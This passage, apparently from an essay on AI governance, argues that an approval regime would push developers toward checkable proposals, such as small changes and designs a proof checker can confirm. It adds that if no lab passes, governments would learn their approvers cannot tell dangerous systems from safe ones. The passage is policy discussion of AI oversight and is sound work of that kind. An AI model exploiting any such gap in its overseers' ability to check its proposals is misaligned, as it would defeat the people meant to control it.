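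Developers would also have a reason to make proposals easier to check, which they largely lack now. They could divide a large change into small ones, or ask their systems for designs whose important properties a proof checker can confirm. Some laboratories would probably pass after a few months of this work. If none could, governments would know that the people approving new systems could not tell the dangerous ones from the safe ones, and would have to decide whether to let the approvals continue.
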